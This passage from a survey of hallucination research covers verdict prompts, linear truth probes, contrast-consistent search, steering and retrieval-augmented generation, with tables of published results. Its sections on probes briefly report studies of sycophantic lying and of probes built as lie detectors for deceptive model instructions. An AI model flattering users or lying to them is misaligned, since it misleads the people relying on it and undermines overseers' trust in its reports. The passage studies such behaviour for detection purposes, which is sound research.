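The document around a claim can also make a false answer almost unavoidable. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". No list of names would be true. The model could write that it has no idea, but this is improbable because people rarely start a sentence this way and then retract it. A verdict prompt with the claim "San Salami has 15 elves" is more useful because "False" is an ordinary next word there.

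The same problem came up in 2020, soon after OpenAI gave some users access to GPT-3, then a base model. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (Kevin Lacker, 2020), Lacker started each session with sample questions and answers. GPT-3 did well on simple factual questions, but it also answered nonsense questions, saying that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker concluded that it wasn't quite able to say that a question was nonsense or to answer "I don't know".

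*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a reply by Nick Cammarata, who changed Lacker's prompt so that the AI in the text would answer sensible questions and say "yo be real" to nonsense. GPT-3 then rejected nonsense questions. Cammarata thought this was because the model continues the text as the AI described in it would. Lacker's original prompt had not indicated that the AI ever objected to a question.

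The changed prompt did not settle what GPT-3 was detecting. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, used a similar prompt. A commenter there noted that OpenAI's standard question-and-answer prompt similarly offered "Unknown" as a reply. Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that the model was distinguishing ordinary questions from unusual ones, and that it would reject meaningful questions on obscure subjects.

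An informal trial with text-davinci-002, a post-trained version of GPT-3, supported part of his suspicion. The model seemed to treat any question it couldn't answer as nonsense. When the prompt also allowed "don't know", the model gave that reply to a question about President Warren Harding's great-grandparents and still answered "yo be real" to a nonsense question about a poppycock's "inner confabulation". A handful of questions is weak evidence, but it may be worth adding a third label to verdict prompts for claims the model can't judge, with examples of its use.

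A model that knows nothing about a subject may be guessing when it judges whether a claim about it is true. Lee, Hsu and Chen (2024) warn of this in *LLM Hallucination Reasoning with Zero-shot Knowledge Test* and propose a separate check for missing knowledge. They add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's name and measure how much the model's predictions change. If the model knows nothing about the subject, the predictions should change little. They tested a Llama 2 chat model, which is fine-tuned, so their results are only a comparison for models without fine-tuning. They identified 77% of the fabricated answers in one set of questions, while SelfCheckGPT, which looks for disagreement between sampled answers, flagged only 6%.

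### What a correct verdict proves

Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a language model's output is best understood as role play, in which the model continues the text as a suitable character would. On this view, the river prompt leads the model to predict what an editor with an atlas would write. Others take a model's reliable judgments as evidence that it knows the facts.

The two views differ on what should happen when the supposed writer changes. Suppose the document is now a page from a forum whose members deny the Moon landings, and the claim is that astronauts walked on the Moon in 1969. On the role-play account, P(True) should fall because the likely writer would reject the claim, whereas it should stay the same if the verdict is the model's own belief. The small arithmetic models that Joshi and colleagues trained fit the role-play account, since they gave false answers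 under the names of untruthful authors.

But a model also needs knowledge to predict what an accurate editor would write. If nothing it has learned bears on where the Vistula ends, describing a careful editor in the prompt will not produce a reliable verdict. Someone can accept the role-play account and still think the model has stored the fact. On this weaker view, the verdict should stay the same when the tester rewords the claim, reorders the examples or replaces "True" and "False" with other labels, as long as the prompt describes the same writer. For sorting claims, this stability matters more than whether the model has beliefs.

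Even stable verdicts may reflect only what people usually write. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not separate the truth from what humans say. They looked for knowledge specific to one model by training P(IK) on two models that had learned from different data. On trivia questions that only the first model answered correctly, its average score was 0.46, against 0.41 for the second. On questions that only the second answered correctly, the first averaged 0.41 and the second 0.48. The scores therefore reflected something about each model as well as the general difficulty of the questions, but the differences between the models were small.

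If the role-play account is right, naming a reliable source in the prompt should help, but there is little evidence that it does in base models. The 60% accuracy on TruthfulQA, which is not far above chance, came from a carefully optimised prompt that makes a base model behave like a helpful assistant. In the *HACK* experiments, an instruction to be truthful led to an error. Describing the writer seems to be a poor substitute for giving labelled examples, which also show the model what task to perform.

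The user should read the probabilities of both verdicts, whatever source the prompt names, because a single sampled word doesn't show how unsure the model is.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Kadavath and colleagues found that answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were more accurate than answers overall, and that this gap grew with model size. They took this as a sign that models get better at judging answers faster than they get better at writing them, which fits the intuition that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The gap shows that the model's verdict adds information about whether an answer is correct. But the size of the gap also depends on how many correct answers the cut-off rejects, so it doesn't directly compare the two abilities.

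Checking an answer is easier than finding it when the claim itself contains what is needed to check it. Confirming that 8,633 is 89 × 97 takes one multiplication, while finding those factors may take many attempts. But a model that must give a one-word verdict cannot write out even that multiplication, which may be one reason so many arithmetic answers scored above 0.5.

Checking a birthday allows no such shortcut, because it requires the same stored fact as writing it. Suppose that, for each of many people, a calibrated model gives one date a probability of 0.10 and spreads the rest evenly over the other dates. If it always writes the most probable date, it is right for 10% of the people. A tester then shows it each person's real birthday next to a random wrong date. The real birthday is the most probable date 10% of the time and the wrong one almost never is, so most pairs are ties. If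 the model chooses the more probable date and guesses when they tie, it is right about 55% of the time. This score can't be compared directly with the 10%, because random guessing would score 50% on this test and 0.3% on writing the date.

How well a model detects false claims also depends on their source. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could judge answers from smaller models more easily than answers from larger ones. A model's own errors may be especially hard for it to reject, because it generated them as plausible answers. A test that uses random wrong answers will therefore probably overestimate how well P(True) catches the model's own fabrications.

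## Looking for a truth signal inside the model

A verdict prompt shows only a model's final output. Before it predicts a word, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at each of several dozen layers. If these activations differ consistently between true and false statements, a probe can detect the difference, perhaps even when the model's verdict is wrong.

### Fitting a linear probe

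The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect statements with reliable labels, about half of them true.
2. Run each statement through the model and save the activations for one token at one layer.
3. Fit the probe to predict the label from those activations.
4. Test the probe on statements about other topics and with other wording.

The model's weights stay the same, but people supply labelled examples, including the false ones that make detection possible in Karbasi and colleagues' theorem.

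If x is the list of activations for a statement, a linear probe computes:

p(true | x) = σ(θ · x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The probe multiplies each activation in x by its weight in θ, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Geometrically, it measures how far x lies along θ. Researchers call θ a truth direction if it separates true statements from false ones.

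One common way to choose θ is logistic regression, which minimises the cross-entropy loss on the labels. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also used a simpler rule, which subtracts the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, averaging (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The difference between these averages, θ, is (2, 0), so the second activation doesn't affect the probe's output. A new statement at (2.5, 4) is 0.5 above the midpoint on the first activation, so its score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the probe gives it a σ(1) = 0.73 probability of being true.

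The fourth step is essential because real models have thousands of activations per token. With 4,096 activations, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of 1,000 statements perfectly, even a random one, so only its accuracy on new statements is evidence of a signal.

The choice of token matters too, because a token's activations can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Marks and Tegmark looked for the right token and layer in Llama 2 base models using two prompts. One ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and the other was the same but named Toronto. They copied activations from the Toronto prompt into the Chicago prompt, one token and layer at a time, and measured how far the verdict moved towards "TRUE".

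The swap had a large effect at the city's name, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt. Activations at the end of the prompt already encode the model's upcoming answer, so a probe there may detect only that answer. Marks and Tegmark therefore placed their probes at the end of the statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they used the activations at the full stop in layer 15.

### Searching without truth labels

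*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, a way to find a truth direction without labels. The method turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", exactly one of which is true.

The method first subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply read the last word. It then looks for a probe whose outputs for the two versions, p⁺ and p⁻, minimise:

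L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises the useless solution of scoring everything 0.5. A pair scored 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while a pair scored 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", since reversing all of a probe's answers can leave the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and reported the better result, so their evaluation used labels to a small extent.

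Of the six models tested, GPT-J is the closest to a plain base model. On GPT-J, the search averaged 61.7% accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 56.0% for prompting with a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 78.1%, so GPT-J's activations contained much more usable information than the search found. Some of the datasets involved classifying film reviews as positive or negative, or sorting news articles by topic, so the averages only roughly measure how well these methods detect factual truth.

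*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out a more basic problem, which is that even after the yes-or-no wording is removed, the most prominent remaining difference within the pairs may not be knowledge. Suppose every question comes with the opinion of someone called Alice. One answer in each pair agrees with her and the other disagrees, so agreement with Alice satisfies the loss as well as truth does. A tester can check for this by adding random opinions to the questions and seeing whether the probe's predictions follow them.

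### Early probes and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used labels to train their probes, which were small neural networks. They used OPT 6.7B, a base model from Facebook, and 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They trained the probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth.

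In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment with the base model LLaMA 30B. Accuracy on the same six topics ranged from 69% to 88%, although they kept the best of ten probes in each case, which inflates the results. They then added "not" to some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

| Layer (of 60) | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on other negations |
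|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| 56 | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| 52 | 81% | 37% | 60% |

An accuracy of 37% is well below chance, so the probes had learned something whose relation to truth reverses when "not" appears. That something may be word association, since "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together whether or not the sentence denies the connection. The last column is stronger evidence against the probes, because those probes did only slightly better than chance even after training on the original version of every test statement and on 550 negated statements about companies.

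Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that these probes had probably not found a representation of truth. A better choice of data, layer or probe might still find one. Any test of a probe should at least include negated statements, because a probe that detects association instead of truth will misclassify them.

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) addressed the negation problem with a classifier that uses two directions instead of one. The second direction can correct for a feature whose relationship to truth reverses between positive and negated statements. The classifier distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

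### Truth or plausibility?

A probe might also respond to how likely the text is. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between truth and the probability that the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model gave each statement. For statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", the correlation was 0.85, but for their negations it was −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although that makes the sentence false. For statements about what Spanish words mean in English, the correlation was 0.95, and for their negations it was −0.89.

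As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on text that made no factual claims and ended in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token. This plausibility probe classified the Spanish translations accurately but did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. Adding negated city statements to the city training data improved results on negated translations, which plausibility can't explain.

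Their probes also worked across very different subjects. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. Topic or vocabulary can hardly explain this result, but the probes could still be detecting plausibility, because true translations are also the probable ones.

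The results depended on model size. In the smallest Llama 2 model, number comparisons clustered by surface features such as the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger" and "smaller" statements separated true from false in opposite directions. They shared a direction only in the largest model. A probe's success in one model is therefore weak evidence that it would work in a smaller one.

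Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that these tests can't separate true statements from "commonly believed" ones, because the statements used were simple and uncontroversial. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies truth probes to things that people of past eras believed, and notes that the probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than truth. To separate truth from these alternatives, a tester needs popular misconceptions and little-known truths, which most datasets of simple statements lack.

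### How pretraining could create the signal

Pretraining has no labels for truth, so it is not obvious why a truth direction should form. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that one forms because false statements tend to appear near other false statements, so a model that detects the first can better predict the next. Joshi and colleagues' persona hypothesis is similar, but it relies on differences in style between sources, which this explanation does not require.

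Ravfogel and colleagues built a miniature version. Each training text had four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. With many possible attributes, knowing whether the text is truthful lowers the loss on the second attribute by:

−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

This saving is 0.69 nats when half the texts are truthful and 0.06 when 99% are. Even the smaller saving was enough for a linear truth signal to form. A one-layer model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of training. After about 7,500 batches, the signal appeared abruptly, and the model became less confident about the second attribute when the first was false. The signal never formed when every text was truthful.

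The mechanism compares the attribute in the text with the one the model has stored. In simplified form, the model adds the vectors for the subject and the attribute it has just read. If the attribute matches the stored one, parts of the two vectors cancel, and the sum is shorter than it would be after a mismatch. A later step rescales all vectors to the same length, which makes the next prediction sharper after a true statement.

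There is little evidence that real text has this pattern. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, 2.1% of the events had a label meaning "certainly false". Two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an event happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place also counts as "false".

Tests on Llama 3 8B, a real base model, support the hypothesis better. In the middle and late layers, a linear classifier was over 95% accurate at separating true from false statements about which languages people speak. When two false sentences came before a new one, the model gave the correct answer less than a quarter of the probability it gave after two true sentences.

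"True" in the miniature world means "matches what the model memorised". If real models use a similar comparison, the signal could not flag an invented birthday for a person the model has never read about, because the model would have no memory that conflicts with it.

### Recognising a name

For unknown people, a more useful signal may be whether the model recognises a name as one it can recall facts about. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions that indicate this for the names of entities such as athletes and films. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list.

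Ferrando and colleagues trained the autoencoders on a base model, but changing the activations along these directions also affected whether the chat version refused to answer. They take this to mean that the model learned the recognition mechanism in pretraining and that chat training then connected it to refusal.

These directions also interfere with the parts of the network that normally carry facts about a name to the point where the model writes its answer. They could help identify claims that lack support, but they can't sort true claims from false ones about a familiar name, because "Marie Curie was born in 1867" and "Marie Curie was born in 1871" concern the same person. A model may also recognise someone without having stored the relevant fact, so a test of this signal should include obscure facts about famous people.

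### What post-training changes

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with its post-trained versions. They trained difference-of-means probes on five sets of simple statements and tested them on a sixth. The table shows the probes' accuracy for the base model and for the Instruct version, which went through every stage of post-training.

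| Test set | Base probe, base model | Instruct probe, Instruct model | Base probe, Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81% | 95% | 96% |
| Spanish translations | 97% | 95% | 99% |
| Inventors | 93% | 89% | 92% |
| Animal classes | 97% | 99% | 96% |
| Chemical elements | 92% | 96% | 95% |
| General facts | 77% | 82% | 81% |

A probe trained on the base model worked about as well on the Instruct model as one trained on the Instruct model itself, so the truth direction changed little in post-training. However, Du and colleagues read the activations at the end of a prompt with four solved examples, just before the model answered, so their probes may partly measure the upcoming answer.

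The direction associated with refusing harmful requests did change. The base model refused 21% of such requests and the Instruct model 98%. Adding its own refusal direction made the Instruct model refuse every harmless request in the test, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Refusing harmful requests is different from admitting ignorance, which Du and colleagues did not study.

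*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that post-training reorganises how models represent truth. This is compatible with Du and colleagues' finding, because the later paper also covers sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The base model represented sycophantic lies more like other falsehoods than the post-trained model did. Post-training may leave the representation of simple factual statements, which Du and colleagues tested, unchanged.

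Post-training can also change whether a model's answers use a signal already present in the model. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions on statements with and without "not". Probes detected the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly when asked. Post-training largely fixed the answers. In the models where Laubrock traced the change, it appeared by the middle layers in the activations for the tokens after the statement. This suggests that the models had learned to use information they already represented.

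Post-training can make a model worse at reporting information that probes can find inside it. Base models answered poorly when asked whether German texts came from a person or an AI, even though probes separated the texts well. Post-training reduced the accuracy of the answers further on average.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Laubrock's base models show that a probe can find information that a model's answers don't reflect. Researchers test whether a direction affects the output by adding it to the activations while the model runs, a method called steering.

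Marks and Tegmark steered Llama 2 as it judged Spanish translations. They added θ to the activations of false statements, subtracted it from those of true ones, and recorded the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). Suppose that before steering this average is −0.8 for false statements and +0.8 for true ones, and steering raises the average for false statements to +0.4. That is a shift of 1.2 out of a possible 1.6, so the effect is 0.75. An effect of 1 means steering makes the model treat false statements just like true ones.

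| Data used to find θ | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Number comparisons | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

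In the smaller model, the difference-of-means direction affected the output much more than the logistic regression direction, although both kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much its direction influences the output.

In the last row, a direction found from likely and unlikely text that contained no factual claims also shifted the verdicts substantially. Probable and true translations largely coincide, so this experiment can't show whether the model responded to truth or probability. Steering on negated translations would help separate the two.

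To test the effect on what the model writes, Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B several false sentences followed by an unfinished one, and added three times the difference of means at layer 11. This usually made the correct completion more probable. The result is better evidence for someone who wants a base model to write fewer false statements, but it covers only one kind of fact, and steering can't supply a fact the model never stored.

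Steering also shows only that changing the activations along a direction changes the output. The model may not use that direction when no one intervenes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found signs that the most general truth directions, which work across many kinds of statement, may not causally affect whether a model's output is truthful. So a working probe doesn't show that a base model uses the signal when it writes, and a user who wants to benefit from the signal has to run the probe.

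### How far one probe carries

A probe is most useful if it works on claims unlike those it was trained on. Recent results disagree about how often this happens. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on single statements in Llama 3.1 8B also worked on pairs joined by "and" or "or", although "or" was harder on several topics. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally failed on new tasks, and that when each probe was restricted to a few activations, probes for different tasks used almost entirely different ones.

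The kind of task explains part of the disagreement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual claims and in later layers for reasoning. Task difficulty and prompt instructions also affected how well the probes worked. A probe fitted to one layer on easy facts may miss a signal that appears in a different layer for other claims.

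Similar problems affect probes that judge a model's own answers. Laubrock cites *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), by Orgad, Toker and colleagues, as evidence that probes can detect whether an answer is correct better than is possible from the answer alone. Ravfogel and colleagues cite the same paper to warn that such signals can be specific to one dataset.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a control for any probe, which is to hold constant the property it is supposed to detect. The paper applied this to probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions, a common way to build a lie detector. The test responses stated no value, so they did not differ in whether they were lies. The probes still distinguished the instructions, so their high scores did not show that they detected lying.

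Yona and colleagues go further and argue that the activations often lack the information needed to recognise errors. They cite probes that fail on new tasks and errors that models make with high confidence. The failed transfer is weak evidence, because the signal may be in a different place for each task. The study of confident errors by Simhi and colleagues measured certainty from output probabilities and repeated answers, so it doesn't show that the activations lacked this information.

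A direct test would take right and wrong answers that a base model gave with equal confidence, train a probe on the model's activations for some of them, and score it on the rest. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 would mean that the activations contain information about correctness that the model's probabilities don't. A score near 0.5 at every layer, with plenty of examples, would support Yona and colleagues' view.

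## Giving the model sources before it writes

Probes, verdict prompts and repeated samples can only bring out information that a base model has already stored. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) leaves the weights unchanged but adds to the model's input a document that states a missing fact. The model can then copy or paraphrase the document instead of recalling the fact.

Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that a model must make false statements about a document in its input, because software that can check the output against the document can discard whatever fails the check. Their reasoning also supports having the model look up facts in a database as it writes, even if the database is built entirely from its training data. This could prevent many of the invented references that the singleton rate does not explain.

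### From a question to a prompt

A typical system works in six steps:

1. Split the documents into short passages. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, cut Wikipedia into passages of 100 words.
2. Search the passages for ones that resemble the question. The older method, BM25, scores the words they share. Newer methods turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers and look for lists that are close together.
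3. Rank the best few results again with a slower and more careful method.
4. Insert the top passages into the prompt, before the question.
5. Let the model continue the text.
6. Attach a citation or a quotation that shows where the answer came from.

The answer can get lost at any step. For example, splitting a text may put "She was born in 1902" in one passage and the woman's name in the one before it, so a search for her name will miss the date.

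A base model can do the second ranking itself. Ram and colleagues took the top 16 BM25 results for an unfinished text and chose the passage that made the text's last 16 tokens most probable. The smallest GPT-2 model, with 110 million weights, ranked passages almost as well as the largest, with 1.5 billion.

A larger collection of documents gives the search more chances to find both the answer and irrelevant material. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025), adding a large web crawl to a collection based on Wikipedia changed accuracy on SimpleQA only slightly. Wikipedia and a set of supplied links already covered most of those questions, so the result may not hold for subjects that Wikipedia omits.

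### Better prediction is not the same as fewer false claims

Early work on retrieval mostly measured how well a model predicted text. In 2020, Khandelwal and colleagues introduced the nearest-neighbour language model, which needs no further training. As Ram and colleagues describe it, the software looks for places in a stored collection where the model's activations resembled its current ones, and notes which token came next in each. It then mixes those tokens with the model's own predictions:

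p(token) = λ × p_neighbours(token) + (1 − λ) × p_model(token)

According to *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), the method improves perplexity and adaptation to new subjects. Its main drawback is that it must store a list of activations for every token in the collection.

Suppose a model gives the correct year of an event a probability of 0.02 and a wrong year 0.30. The neighbours give the correct year 0.80 and the wrong one 0. With λ = 0.25, the correct year rises to 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.215, and the wrong one falls to 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225. The loss on the correct year drops from 3.91 to 1.54, a large improvement in prediction, but the wrong year is still the most probable.

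Ram and colleagues used a simpler method that works with any model. They put the best passage in front of the text and repeated the search every four tokens, using the last 32 tokens as the query. On Wikipedia articles, this lowered the perplexity of the largest GPT-2 model from 20.0 to 16.6. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The OPT base models improved more, and the version with 6.7 billion weights matched the one with 66 billion. But a passage on the same topic also makes names, vocabulary and style easier to predict, so the lower perplexity doesn't show how many false claims disappeared.

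Their question-answering tests are more relevant. They gave LLaMA base models two Wikipedia passages per question and no solved examples, and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer.

| Model | Natural Questions, no passages | With two passages | TriviaQA, no passages | With two passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 10.3% | 28.0% | 47.5% | 56.0% |
| LLaMA 13B | 12.0% | 31.0% | 54.8% | 60.1% |
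| LLaMA 33B | 13.7% | 32.3% | 58.3% | 62.7% |

On Natural Questions, giving the smallest model passages helped it far more than adding 26 billion weights would have. Wikipedia was part of LLaMA's training data, so the models had probably seen many of these facts and failed to recall them. This supports Kalai and Vempala's argument for having models look things up even in their own training data. Some of the gain may come from wording, though, because a model that copies from a passage is more likely to match the reference answer exactly than one that gives the same answer in its own words.

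### Base models with weaker search

Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, ran a larger test on four base models and their post-trained versions. They marked an answer correct if it contained a reference answer, which allows more variation in wording. They instructed the model to extract the answer from the passages or reply "NO-RES" if none contained it. In a second prompt, they also asked for a "Proof", a quotation from the passages, and included one solved example. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions.

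| Base model | No passages | 1 passage | 10 passages | 10 passages, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.2% | 23.9% | 31.5% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0% | 27.0% | 28.7% | 40.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.1% | 24.3% | 28.9% | 40.2% |
| Falcon 7B | 15.3% | 17.1% | 22.3% | 26.7% |
| *Questions with an answer in the passages* | – | 25.0% | 60.9% | 60.9% |

When the models got only one passage from the search, the search was the main weakness, because only a quarter of the passages it returned contained an answer. Llama 2 and Mistral did worse with that one passage than with none.

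With ten passages, the models also often failed to use answers they had been given. An answer appeared in the passages for 60.9% of the questions, but no model got more than 40.2% right, so each missed at least a third of the questions whose answer was in the passages. That figure somewhat overstates the reading problem, because an answer can appear in a passage by coincidence. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) describe a question about the subject of a Justin Bieber song. The reference answer is Rihanna, but one matching passage mentions her only in a sentence about Icelandic musicians. When they used a second language model to check such matches for Natural Questions, the share of questions with a supporting document fell from 73.9% to 66.2%.

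The prompt that asked for a proof gave the best results, but asking for evidence may not be the only reason. The solved example showed the models what to do, and the reply limit rose from 15 tokens to 200, which left more room for a correct answer to appear somewhere in the reply.

The base models were usually more accurate than their post-trained versions, but part of the difference comes from the test. Post-trained models tended to begin with phrases such as "Based on the provided documents", which used up much of the 15-token limit. They also declined to answer more often, by replying "NO-RES". With one passage per TriviaQA question, the base version of Llama 2 was 23 percentage points more accurate than the chat version. The gap fell to 11 points when Cuconasu and colleagues removed the option to decline.

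These base models are all small and date from 2023 or 2024. A larger or newer one would probably read retrieved passages better, but the results show that a base model can use them without any training for the task.

### When the passages lack the answer

A passage can be about the right subject and still not answer the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which famous laboratory contained the room 404 that supposedly gave the web's "404" error its name. A passage that explains how mistyped addresses cause the error is highly relevant but doesn't mention a laboratory.

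*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if there is some plausible answer to the question given the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition does not depend on the correct answer, so a system can apply it to questions that nobody has answered yet. Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted to judge sufficiency, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

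They then tested how post-trained models from 2024 responded, which is a comparison for base models. Retrieved passages made the models less willing to abstain:

| Post-trained model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Many of the new answers were correct. But when the passages did not contain enough information to answer the question, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The passages may not explain the whole increase, because questions for which a search finds too little may also be harder.

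Base models have more trouble declining to answer. In the experiments by Cuconasu and colleagues, the base version of Llama 2 rarely replied "NO-RES" when the passages lacked the answer. The chat version did so 30% of the time when it had one passage, and all versions declined less often as the number of passages grew. The base models often gave a correct answer that was not in the passages, presumably from memory. A user who needs answers from particular documents can't rely on those replies to show what the documents contain.

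Neither of the prompts in that study included an example of declining. A prompt with at least one unanswerable question may work better, much as a changed prompt led GPT-3 to reject nonsense:

```
Passage: The Danube rises in the Black Forest and flows into the Black Sea.
Question: Which sea does the Danube flow into?
Answer: the Black Sea

Passage: The Rhine passes Basel, Strasbourg and Cologne.
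Question: How long is the Rhine?
Answer: not in the passage
```

The retrieved passage and the user's question would follow in the same form.

A model that declines whenever the context is insufficient also loses some correct answers. The post-trained models that Joren and colleagues tested still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, by using stored knowledge, combining clues or guessing between a few options. The researchers therefore fitted a simple classifier to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence. For open models, the confidence score was P(True), computed from 20 sampled answers. On some sets of questions, the answers this system kept were up to 10% more accurate than those kept by filtering on confidence alone. It made no difference for Gemma on a set of multi-step questions. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged, so someone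 could apply it to a base model, but the published gains come from post-trained models.

### When the model misreads a good passage

A model given a passage that contains the answer can still get it wrong. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 17,790 responses from six post-trained models that had received source texts, and paid annotators to mark every phrase that the sources contradicted or did not support. In one case, the source recommended 3D ultrasound scans between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and said the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The response said the best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks. Both numbers are in the source, so a reader who checked only whether they appeared there would not notice the error.

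Annotators found at least one such phrase in 43.1% of all responses and 29.1% of answers to questions. Unsupported additions were more common than contradictions. Some of those additions may be true, because the annotators judged agreement with the source, not factual accuracy. GPT-4 had a marked phrase in 48 of its 989 answers to questions (about 5%), compared with 510 (52%) for the smallest Llama 2 chat model. Longer answers tended to contain more marked phrases, with an average of 0.21 per answer in the shortest third and 0.87 in the longest third.

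Gu and colleagues found that the benefit of reading a source depends on the model and the passage. They tested small nanochat models, several of which had extra fine-tuning, so the results are again a comparison. When given 200 words of web text around the answer to a Natural Questions item, models with about two billion weights answered roughly half of the questions correctly, up from about a quarter without the text. On SQuAD, a set of reading questions, the same models scored 74% to 78% with the original Wikipedia passages and 54% to 59% with web text that contained the same answers. Models with 561 million weights almost always failed, whatever they read.

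Retrieval helped most with rare facts. Without a passage, the larger models were more than twice as accurate on answers found in over 50 training documents as on answers found in five or fewer. A passage narrowed that gap but did not close it, so memory still seems to help a model interpret the passage. Accuracy fell as Gu and colleagues added more irrelevant passages.

### Citations that do not support the answer

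A citation lets a reader check an answer if it leads to text that supports the answer. Base models often fail to cite such text. Cuconasu and colleagues counted how often a model's answer appeared in the "Proof" it wrote. With ten passages per TriviaQA question, this happened 68% of the time for Mistral, 64% for Llama 3 and 47% for Llama 2. The figure was under 2% for Falcon, which often gave no proof.

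Those figures don't show how often the proof was sound. The test checked whether the quotation contained the answer, but not whether it came from the passages or supported the answer. For example, one question asked who played the Penguin in the television series *Batman*. According to the retrieved passage, Burgess Meredith played the part on television, and a screenwriter wrote it for Danny DeVito in a later film. The chat version of Llama 2 answered "Danny DeVito" and passed the test by quoting the sentence about the film, which contained his name.

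Software can easily check whether a quotation appears word for word in a source. Deciding whether the quotation supports the answer is much harder, and belongs with the methods that search for evidence after a model has written a claim.

### Which failures cause the most errors

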